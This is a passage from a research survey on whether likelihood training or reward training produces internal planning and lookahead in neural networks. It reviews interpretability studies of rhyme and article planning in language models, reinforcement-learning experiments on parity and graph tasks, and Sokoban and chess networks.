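\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid p) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)\right]
$$

The second term is ordinary teacher forcing on the answer. The first is a policy gradient that raises the probability of reasoning that makes the answer easier to predict. A likelihood score can therefore credit tokens for their consequences, as long as the model generated some of the text the prediction depends on.

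The researchers compared this reward with the usual reward for correct answers and with the plain probability of the reference answer, which on average equals a reward for matching that answer exactly. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, and lower is better.

| Training | Correct, greedy | Correct, sampled | Perplexity |
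|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Supervised, without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

With greedy decoding, the three rewards did about equally well. The log-probability reward did much worse when the model sampled its answer, because it trains the model to give some probability to every plausible answer. The low score of supervised training is weak evidence about the objective, since that model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

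Long answers gave a very different result. A 100-token answer at a perplexity of 3 has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which gives the model practically nothing to learn from. The logarithm of that probability still distinguishes better reasoning from worse. But when Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the logarithm to train models to write mathematical proofs, the models almost stopped reasoning in words. The average length of a Llama model's reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and its perplexity ended at 3.04, the same as after supervised training.

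At the start of training, shorter reasoning tended to come with a higher log-probability for the answer, which explains why training initially favoured brevity. Penalising short reasoning or adding a stronger KL penalty preserved the reasoning but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that, in an earlier study, training with a related reward eventually beat supervised training on long answers, after running for about ten times as long.

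They also suggest that a long answer may give the model enough tokens to reason internally while it writes, so that it no longer needs to reason beforehand. That reasoning would be lookahead, or something close to it, hidden in the activations. They didn't test this idea, and confirming it would require measurements inside the model, not just scores for finished answers.

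## Evidence of planning inside language models

Researchers have tested whether language models look ahead by searching the models' hidden states for words not yet written, and by changing those states to see what happens to the text. When a model has had no post-training, these experiments also show what likelihood training can produce by itself.

### Reading a later word from hidden states

The simplest tool is a probe, which is trained to predict a later word from a hidden state. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information. For example, a probe might predict "cow" from a hidden state that encodes a farm setting, because stories set on farms often mention cows. It would often be right whether or not the model had already selected that word.

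Hanna and Ameisen therefore look for causal evidence of both their conditions for latent planning. In their terms, a representation shows forward planning if it causes the model to produce a later word, and backward planning if it also shapes the words leading up to that word. The early representation of Austin in their Texas example probably shows only forward planning.

Several studies only decode information about upcoming text from a model's hidden states. In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and others decoded upcoming tokens from single hidden states but didn't call this planning. In 2025, Zhichen Dong and others probed hidden states at the end of a prompt for information about the coming response, and treated success as evidence of planning.

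Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar experiment and added a causal test. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence with a new animal in it. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced every hidden state at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each model they tested, the output switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The wording before the animal didn't point to a particular one either, since many animals could be "small" and "curious". However, they replaced the hidden states at only one token, so a plan spread over several tokens could have survived.

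In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode whole paragraphs from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model, at the blank line before each paragraph. They used a linear map to turn the hidden states into a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, and another model to turn the summary into text. The decoded text had an average similarity of 0.55 to the real paragraph. The average was 0.20 for text written without any context, 0.50 when the model was shown the first five tokens of the real paragraph, and 0.82 for a fresh attempt with the full context.

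Pochinkov and colleagues also pasted the saved states into a copy of the model with an empty prompt and let it write, which gave a similarity of 0.43. The states therefore contain enough information to start a related paragraph. But the original model could still read all the earlier text, so this doesn't show that it relied on these states. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as decodability, so their result is evidence of planning under their definition but not under Hanna and Ameisen's. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole response from its beginning, they recovered little beyond the general subject.

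In ordinary text, decodable information about later words fades quickly with distance. In *Where's the Plan*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on continuations written by three large open models. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They did much better on rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. Rhyme also suits causal tests, because the first line largely determines how the second should end but leaves the words in between open.

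### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen a rhyme before starting and written towards it.

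The researchers used a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation using a large number of features. Most features are inactive at any one moment, and ideally each stands for a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the Plan* that suppressing the "rabbit" features could lead the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The change in the final word illustrates forward planning, and the loss of the comparison "like a starving" before it illustrates backward planning.

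The researchers also injected features for unrelated words into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In *Planning or Improvisation*, Jacopin (2026) points out some limits of this evidence. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan. Both the model and the transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the whole experiment.

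Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar finding for Claude Opus 4.6, a later post-trained model. The method trains one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the descriptions identified "rabbit" as its intended rhyme in advance. This result alone shows that the rhyme can be decoded from the hidden state, not that it affects the output. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, editing the descriptions changed the model's output in specific examples, but the descriptions can also contain false claims.

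### Choosing an article before its noun

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in the simpler choice between "a" and "an". They tested post-trained Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is" in the sentence about financial records, and these activated other features that promote "an".

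Switching off the planning features made the models less likely to write "an" where they had previously used it correctly. Where they had failed to write "an", multiplying the activations of the same features by five made it much more likely, even in the mid-sized models (4 and 8 billion parameters), while boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. The mid-sized models apparently have the planning mechanism but don't always activate it enough, since far fewer planning features were active when they failed than when they succeeded.

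The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that called for "a". A model can default to "a", the more common article, and needs information about the upcoming noun mainly when the correct article is "an".

When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features, such as those for "accountant", while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. Most of the influence on "an" must therefore pass through intermediate features that help select the article, rather than coming from a direct link between two words that often occur together. The same mechanism appeared in the choice between "is" and "are" before a number. This is evidence against the explanation that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would involve no planning, because it is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single word.

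The mechanism didn't extend to every language. In Spanish, the models had few planning features for choosing between the articles "el" and "la", and changing those features had little effect. The evidence was stronger in Chinese, which uses measure words between numbers and nouns, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle". When Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, how often the model wrote the expected measure word rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for common tasks first, and don't develop one mechanism for all tasks.

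Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They included the base and post-trained versions of every model except Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version. They used steering, which needs no transcoder. To change an answer from "an eye" to "a heart", they averaged the hidden states for questions about hearts and subtracted the average for questions about eyes. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden state of a single token near the end of a question about eyes.

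All 23 models then wrote the new noun more often and shifted towards its article. This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", but they measured how often the model chose correctly, whereas Maar and colleagues counted any shift in the right direction. Maar and colleagues also included an example of each article in their prompts, while Hanna and Ameisen gave only one example.

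Steering is also less precise than changing individual features. The added vector might carry "heart" and "a" as separate pieces of information, so that the noun does not affect the choice of article. Maar and colleagues examined a related possibility by asking Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after four out of seven had been lost. Steering towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" in the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have carried the number as well as the verb. The effect was unusually strong for this question, since across all test questions whose correct answer was 3, steering produced "is" only about 9% of the time.

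### Writing towards a rhyme

A rhyme requires planning over a longer distance than an article such as "a" or "an" does. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen-3 models complete the couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme.

The features suggested a mechanism closer to improvisation than Claude's. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model began the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy the sound of "stayed" forward. It finished with "where the shadows laid". When the researchers boosted the end-of-line features near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early.

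To test forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given how often they normally rhyme.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared the second line written under this intervention with the original second line. They removed the last word from each and had the model fill it in, still steered towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from the new line, but it did so about equally often from both. In the larger models, the intervention had changed the middle of the line, but not in a way that clearly led to the new rhyme.

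Maar and colleagues found backward planning in couplets with a different test. After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B might continue "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain" instead. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word and had the model complete what remained. "And stood for years, enduring sun and" leads naturally to "rain", even without a first line to rhyme with. In all 23 models, the shortened lines led to their original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs.

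These results are easier to reconcile if most of the preparation happens in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect of steering to two attention heads, components that copy information between positions. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mainly affected the output near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen found features in some Qwen couplets that promoted "night" early enough to produce the phrase "in the night". When they used such features to steer ordinary prose, about 10% of the largest model's outputs contained the intended word, remained coherent and had earlier words that were adapted to fit it. A model that chooses "sun and" in order to write "rain" plans backward over only two words. In Claude, the change from a comparison with a rabbit to "a powerful habit" covers more of the line.

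The plans also differ in how specific they are. Maar and colleagues could steer open models towards a family of rhymes much more easily than towards a particular word. When they tried to steer models between "light" and "night", they changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may appear only in larger models.

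### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, but this is weak evidence of planning. If steering makes the hidden state at "brick" resemble the one for "pain", a model could attend to that altered state at the end of the second line and rhyme with "pain" without planning ahead. Steering at the line break is more informative, because to affect the rhyme it must change information that the model moved there before starting the second line and uses later. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and post-trained versions.

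Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run, to examine 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of opening lines for rhyming couplets that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the "fright" line but inserted a hidden state from the "fear" line. If the second line then ended in a word like "appear", that hidden state controlled the rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced one token's hidden states at every layer.

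| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the line break in the single most effective layer switched the rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Around layer 30 of 62, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information, and patching only their contribution switched the rhyme 57% of the time. Ma and Rui found no clear causal effect at the line break in any other model they tested.

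Yet probes could decode the rhyme word from the line break in all three large models. Ma and Rui found that the difference between the probe's accuracy there and at the next token grew with model size in all three families, from 0.11 to 0.38 in Gemma 3. But decodability alone does not establish planning. The patching results indicate that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B use information from the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyme. The information at the line break may be a by-product of attention to that word, like the breadcrumbs in the pre-caching experiments.

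The absence of a causal site at the line break doesn't rule out planning. These models can read the first line at every step, so they don't need to store the rhyme at the line break. They may also form a plan after starting the second line. Ma and Rui tested only forward planning, since they measured the final rhyme and not whether the words before it prepared for it.

In tests published in September 2026, Jacopin went further towards ruling out a plan at the line break in small models, using four base models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. One experiment steered the model at the line break before the fourth line of a poem and let it write the whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the steering did not redirect the rhyme at the end. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon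 found out", which begins with the injected word but keeps the poem's own rhyme.

In a second experiment, which used no features, Jacopin replaced Gemma's entire hidden state at the line break with that of a poem whose third line ended in a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

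### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains some of the differences. The larger Qwen-3 models had stronger planning features, and among the Gemma 3 models, only the largest had a causal site at the line break. But Gemma2 9B also had an effect there, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. Ma and Rui leave open whether the difference comes from the models' architecture or their training.

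The results also depend on how researchers search for a plan. The Claude study traced the final word back to the features that helped cause it. Jacopin looked for features that directly promote rhyming words. This method tends to find features that act just before the word appears and could miss a plan in another form. In one Qwen model, choosing a different feature to inject changed the largest effect from 3.5 times the original probability to 33,860 times. Even then, the injected word had a probability of less than 1%, so reporting only the ratio could make a negligible effect look dramatic.

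A poor measure of success can also reverse a result. In Jacopin's first experiment, steering raised the number of Gemma's lines that ended in the target rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720. But many of the steered lines began with "around" and then repeated it or a similar sound at the end. When Jacopin excluded all lines containing "around", steering instead lowered the count from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this exclusion after seeing the data, but none of the other ways of counting showed convincing redirection either.

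The researchers also define planning differently. Maar and colleagues count the effect of steering at the last word as forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui look for a separate site that takes over control of the rhyme. The next table lists each study's findings and whether its models were post-trained.

| Study | Models | Training stage | A later word or rhyme controls the ending | Earlier words prepare for it |
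|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Post-trained | Yes, from the line break | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Post-trained, with base models tested only on their answers | Yes, mainly in larger models | For articles, but little in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Base and post-trained | Yes, but clearly from the line break in only two model sizes | Yes, more weakly in small models |
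| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Not stated | From the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Base | Not from the line break | No preparation for a rhyme set at the line break |

Ma and Rui must have used a post-trained version of Qwen3-32B, because no public base version exists. The missing information about model versions matters less for their main result, since Maar and colleagues found that both the base and post-trained versions of Gemma3 27B respond to steering at the line break.

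### What pretraining alone produces

Only base models can show what pretraining produces without later training on rewards. The clearest evidence of forward planning in them is that steering at the line break works in the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. These models had moved information about the rhyme to a point before the second line and used it several words later. All the base models that Maar and colleagues tested also produced lines that led to the intended rhyme, and steering them towards a different noun shifted their choice of article. This is good evidence that pretraining can produce at least short-range backward planning.

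Hanna and Ameisen compared base and post-trained Qwen-3 models. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", so post-training isn't necessary for that skill. But only the post-trained models became reliable at choosing "is" before "1", even though the base models could do the arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to training data, because choosing "an" resembles pretraining text, while choosing "is" involves mathematics, a focus of post-training. These tests measured only the models' answers, so they don't show whether the base models used the same planning features.

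Jacopin's negative results also come from base models, but very small ones that struggle with rhyme. The models never rhymed on bare prompts, and rhymed at most 78% of the time when the prompt included several lines of verse. Their failure to store a rhyme at the line break is weak evidence about what pretraining produces in larger models.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" still receives it before predicting the noun. They think that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from whichever article it wrote. Teacher forcing still penalises the wrong article, and the strength of that incentive depends on how often such cases occur in the training data and how much planning would reduce the loss. Hanna and Ameisen think this is why models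 learn to plan for articles before whole lines of verse.

Like the accountant sentence, this evidence doesn't show that the base models choose words to achieve a goal. A model would need to represent likely rhymes even if it were only predicting how poets will finish their lines.

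## Outcome reward and supervised training compared on planning tasks

Comparing base and post-trained language models doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because post-training also changes the data. Small experiments come closer, since researchers can train the same network on the same task, first with likelihood and then with a reward. In games, they can also train a network on rewards alone, without examples to imitate.

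### Rare worked solutions

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of a list of bits. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the parity is their product. Some training examples gave only the product, while others gave the running product after each bit, so the long answer for +1, −1, −1, −1 was +1, −1, +1, −1.

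The long format is easy to learn because each step takes one multiplication. Learning to give the product immediately is very hard, because knowing all but one of the bits reveals nothing about the answer.

With 50 bits and long answers in a quarter of the examples, the network's accuracy under greedy decoding was still near 50%, the same as guessing, after next-token training on about ten million examples. But the network had learned the long answers. When it sampled its tokens, it wrote a long, correct answer about a quarter of the time and a short guess otherwise, so it was right about 62.5% of the time.

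This ability did not show up under greedy decoding, which always picks the more likely next step. Every long answer begins with the first bit, and so do half of the short guesses. If $p$ is the share of long answers, then after writing the first bit the network stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$ and continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$, so greedy decoding stops whenever $p$ is below one third. The experiments showed the same threshold, and when three quarters of the examples had long answers, next-token training alone quickly reached perfect accuracy.

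Reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from 50% to 100% after relatively few examples, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. A reward for the final product was usually enough. The mechanism is easiest to see in STaR, a method that trains a network by next-token prediction on its own correct answers. Long answers are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so keeping only the correct answers changes the share of long ones from $p_n$ to

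$$
p_{n+1} = \frac{p_n}{p_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p_n)} = \frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}.
$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer. A 25% share of long answers therefore rises to 40% after one round, which is above the threshold, and a 1% share passes the threshold after six rounds.

The reward therefore increases how often the network uses a method it has already learned for computing parity, rather than teaching it a new one. Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simpler model that this works efficiently unless long answers are exponentially rare in the number of bits. The network must also have learned from the long answers before reinforcement learning starts. When the researchers started it too early, the answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct.

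Multiplication gave similar results. Networks that almost never multiplied correctly under greedy decoding could reach 100% accuracy after reinforcement learning, even when only a tenth or a quarter of their training examples had shown the working. When the numbers had seven digits and a tenth of the examples showed the working, none of the three networks learned to write it out during next-token training, so reinforcement learning could not amplify that method.

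The researchers also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems, only 5% of which showed the working. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched a model fine-tuned on examples that all showed the working. It then improved further, and its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining by then.

In the parity task, the reward credits a token for its consequences. Writing a second running product instead of stopping is rewarded only at the end, when the answer is correct. But the network doesn't need to look ahead to benefit, because it can write each running product without knowing the final one. If anything, the reward lets the network write out the steps instead of doing a difficult calculation internally.

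### Finding paths in a fixed graph

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a one-layer transformer to find paths in a graph of 100 nodes. The prompt gives a start and a target, and the network writes the nodes in between. Unlike in the path-star task, the graph is always the same, so the network has to store it in its weights. Supervised training uses ten random-walk paths for each of about 20% of the connected pairs of nodes, and the tests use the other pairs.

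If the next node depends only on the target and the current node, which was roughly true in the experiments, maximizing likelihood gives each next node a probability equal to its share of the training examples with that target and current node. Suppose the data contain a path from A to B and another from B to C, but no path to C that passes through A. A person could join the two paths, but the supervised loss does not determine which node the network outputs at A when the target is C, because that combination never occurred in training.

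For the policy gradient, the researchers used an outcome reward of 1 for a valid path to the target and 0 for anything else. They proved that, without a KL penalty, the policy gradient loss is the same as the supervised loss on the correct paths that the network has just generated. Unlike in supervised training, the network keeps generating new paths. If it happens to join a path from A to B with one from B to C, the combined path becomes training data.

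In the experiments, the policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs, whereas further supervised training on the original paths reduced it. This comparison shows the value of exploration more than that of the reward as an objective. In a fairer test, the supervised network would also have trained on new correct paths. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also improved graph path-finding, using multi-token prediction and no reward.

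The policy gradient also reduced the variety of the paths. After the network reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, its output kept narrowing until it produced only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Even when every path receives a reward of 1, training can still sharpen the distribution until one path dominates. A constant reward also sharpened the distribution in translation. A KL penalty preserved more variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

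Wang and colleagues then tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible move. It adjusts each estimate towards the reward for the move plus the highest value available after it. The researchers used the network's logits as the estimates and compared two rewards:

- The outcome reward gives 1 on the step that reaches the target if the whole path is valid, and 0 otherwise.
- The process reward gives 1 for reaching the target, whether or not the path is valid, and subtracts 1 for every step between nodes that no arrow connects.

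With the outcome reward, Q-learning failed almost completely. The network receives no immediate penalty for an invalid jump, and the estimated value of the next node doesn't depend on how the network got there. The logits therefore lose the information about which moves are valid.

The process reward fixed this. In theory, the logit of a node approaches 1 if the step to it is valid and the target can be reached from it, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is. All the good moves get equal logits, so the network's paths stay varied. The network trained with the process reward also did significantly better on new pairs than the one trained with the policy gradient. But the process reward identified which individual steps were invalid, information that the policy gradient's outcome reward didn't provide.

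These logits depend on what can happen later. But in the simplified network that Wang and colleagues analyse, the information about which nodes lead to a target is stored in a table of weights with an entry for every pair of nodes. This resembles a memorised map more than lookahead, which would require the network to compute the route when it receives the prompt.

### A reward for the final answer alone

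*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which each prompt contains a new graph. The prompt lists the arrows of two separate chains of equal length, in any order, and then names a start node. The network writes nodes until it reaches the end of either chain. It earns 1 if that chain contains the start node and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the steps in between.

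The researchers proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no fixed-depth transformer can always name the right end immediately. A one-layer transformer can solve the task by following the arrows one at a time. It can also earn almost the full reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain for a long time, because the reward doesn't depend on the answer's length. Even so, the researchers proved that the policy gradient leads a simplified network to follow the arrows directly, provided that enough training examples start near the end of a chain.

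Suppose an untrained network follows the right arrow 70% of the time and otherwise jumps somewhere at random. It completes two steps correctly in 49% of attempts, but 20 steps in only 0.08%. On long examples it nearly always leaves the correct path, so its final answer is right about half the time regardless of its first steps. Following arrows slightly more often therefore hardly changes the reward on long examples, but it immediately improves the reward on short ones. The proof shows that learning time grows with the square of the chain length when there are enough short examples, and exponentially when there are none.

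The theory assumes that the network begins with a slight preference for following arrows forwards instead of backwards. In the experiments, the researchers dropped this assumption and started the network with small random weights. With chains of 12 nodes, the network named the right end in 99.3% of tests and followed the arrows directly in 94.2%. When trained only on examples that needed at most four steps, it followed the arrows perfectly on tests that needed up to 11.

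They also trained Qwen2.5 3B, a pretrained model, to solve shuffled lists of equations such as $x_7 = x_2 + 5$. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the output followed the required format. The table shows the results on problems that needed 14 steps.

| Steps needed in training problems | Correct answers | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| 1 to 9 | 80.6% | 89.4% |
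| 1 to 4 | 1.2% | 7.3% |

The model generalised when trained on problems of up to nine steps, but not when trained on problems of up to four. Training only on the 14-step problems gave lower accuracy on those problems than training on the full range. In 100 correct solutions the researchers examined, the model first wrote out a plan by tracing the equations back from the target variable to the known value, then carried it out by calculating forwards. It may already have learned to do this during pretraining.

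These experiments show how a reward for the final answer can teach a network to reason step by step, but they give little evidence of internal lookahead. At every step, including the first, the network only needs to follow an arrow from the current node. The path-star networks used the same simple lookup to copy the rest of an arm.

The feedback a model receives also matters more than whether its training is called reinforcement learning. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows this for parity and two similar functions. It analyses a one-layer transformer that combines bits in pairs, so eight bits take three steps. The transformer can learn all three steps in one update, either through reinforcement learning with a reward for each step or through supervised training with teacher forcing.

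Supervised training without teacher forcing takes three updates, one for each step. Until the network gets the first step right, comparing its second step with a fixed correct answer provides little training signal. On the parity task, rewarding only the final answer provides almost no signal. Tsilivis and colleagues overcame this by first training their networks on worked solutions, and Ran-Milo and colleagues by using a task with short examples that a network can solve by chance.

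### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence that reward can produce internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network on levels with four boxes. The network had no built-in search or simulator of the game, although its internal layout matched the board's grid.

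The network learned from scratch over 250 million moves, without examples of solved levels. It received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for solving the level, with a penalty of 0.01 per move. It was trained with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method in which the network has a second output that estimates future reward. Each move received credit for later rewards, discounted by 3% per step, so solving the level 20 moves later added about 5.4 points to a move's credit. After training, the network solved 97.3% of new levels.

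Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes on the network's hidden states did far better than probes on the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes from both ends at once and to replace any that turned out to be blocked.

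To test whether the routes affected the network's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. They changed the hidden states to represent the long solution. The table shows the percentage of levels in which the network followed that solution, averaged over repeated tests.

| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New route for the player | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
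| The same, with random directions in the hidden states | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| New route for a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| The same, with random directions in the hidden states | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Extra time also improved the plans. When the researchers kept the player still for the first five moves, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, and the network solved more of the difficult levels. In one set of 200 levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocked the way to another box. The network solved none of these levels at its normal speed but most of them after waiting. At first, it apparently planned the move that earned an immediate reward, then dropped that move once its plan reached further ahead.

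In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network trained in a similar way. Certain parts of its hidden state represent pushing a box in particular directions. Its weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop.

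This network learned from reward both to look ahead and to choose moves for their effects. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, the plans developed early in training, at about the same time as the ability to benefit from waiting. The network had no one to copy the plans from, so it is hard to see what existing planning ability the reward could have selected.

### Lookahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found lookahead in Leela Chess Zero, often described as a product of reinforcement learning. The program combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers studied the network without the search. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that reads the board once and gives a probability for each legal move.

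The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a much weaker one couldn't. In most of them, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move. They replaced the network's hidden state for one square with the state from a slightly altered board. Replacing the state for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares not directly involved in the first move or the alteration, replacing the state of the most influential one reduced the log-odds by only 0.55.

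One attention head often carried information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. A probe also identified the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. These results apply to difficult puzzles with one clearly best line of play, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that it does compare them and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

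The training signal here differs from the one in Sokoban. The network learned from games that an earlier version had played against itself using search. For each position, the search recorded how often it had explored each move, and the network learned to match those proportions through cross-entropy, the same loss that language models use. A second output learned to predict the result of the game. Training did not use a policy gradient to reward the network's own moves.

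The lookahead therefore developed under a likelihood objective, but the targets came from a search that had already looked ahead. To match them in a single pass, the network had to learn its own way to predict the search's results. The results of earlier games also shaped the targets, because the search relied on a network trained to predict who would win. The chess result shows that likelihood training can produce lookahead when the data come from a good planner, but not that training on ordinary text would have the same effect.

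A network's final output also does not always reflect what its earlier layers computed. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the right move was the network's first choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The lookahead still worked in these positions, but later layers favoured safer moves. Steering the network away from safer moves recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The search would have given almost all its weight to the right move, so the network fell short of its objective.

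### Whether reward creates lookahead

A policy gradient can only strengthen behavior that a network already produces at least occasionally. In the parity experiments, next-token training had taught the network a complete solution, and selection of that solution explains nearly all of the improvement. In the fixed graph, the network had learned individual connections, and exploration joined some of them into new paths.

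The chain experiments began with much less, a network with random weights that sometimes took a correct step by chance. Reward selected for these single steps, but the complete method that resulted was new and worked on longer chains than any in training. The Sokoban network went further and developed an internal search. The +1 reward for each box probably helped, because a network early in training can sometimes push a box onto a target without being able to solve a level. Short chains offer a similarly easy first success.

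So reward can create lookahead in a network that had none, which supports part of the original argument. The evidence doesn't support the claim that only reward can create it, since the chess network learned lookahead by matching the results of a search. A more direct test would be to train the Sokoban network to imitate expert solutions to the same levels, then look for the same plans in its hidden states. Bush and colleagues studied only networks trained by reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether imitation would have produced weaker plans or none.

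## What post-training changes in large language models

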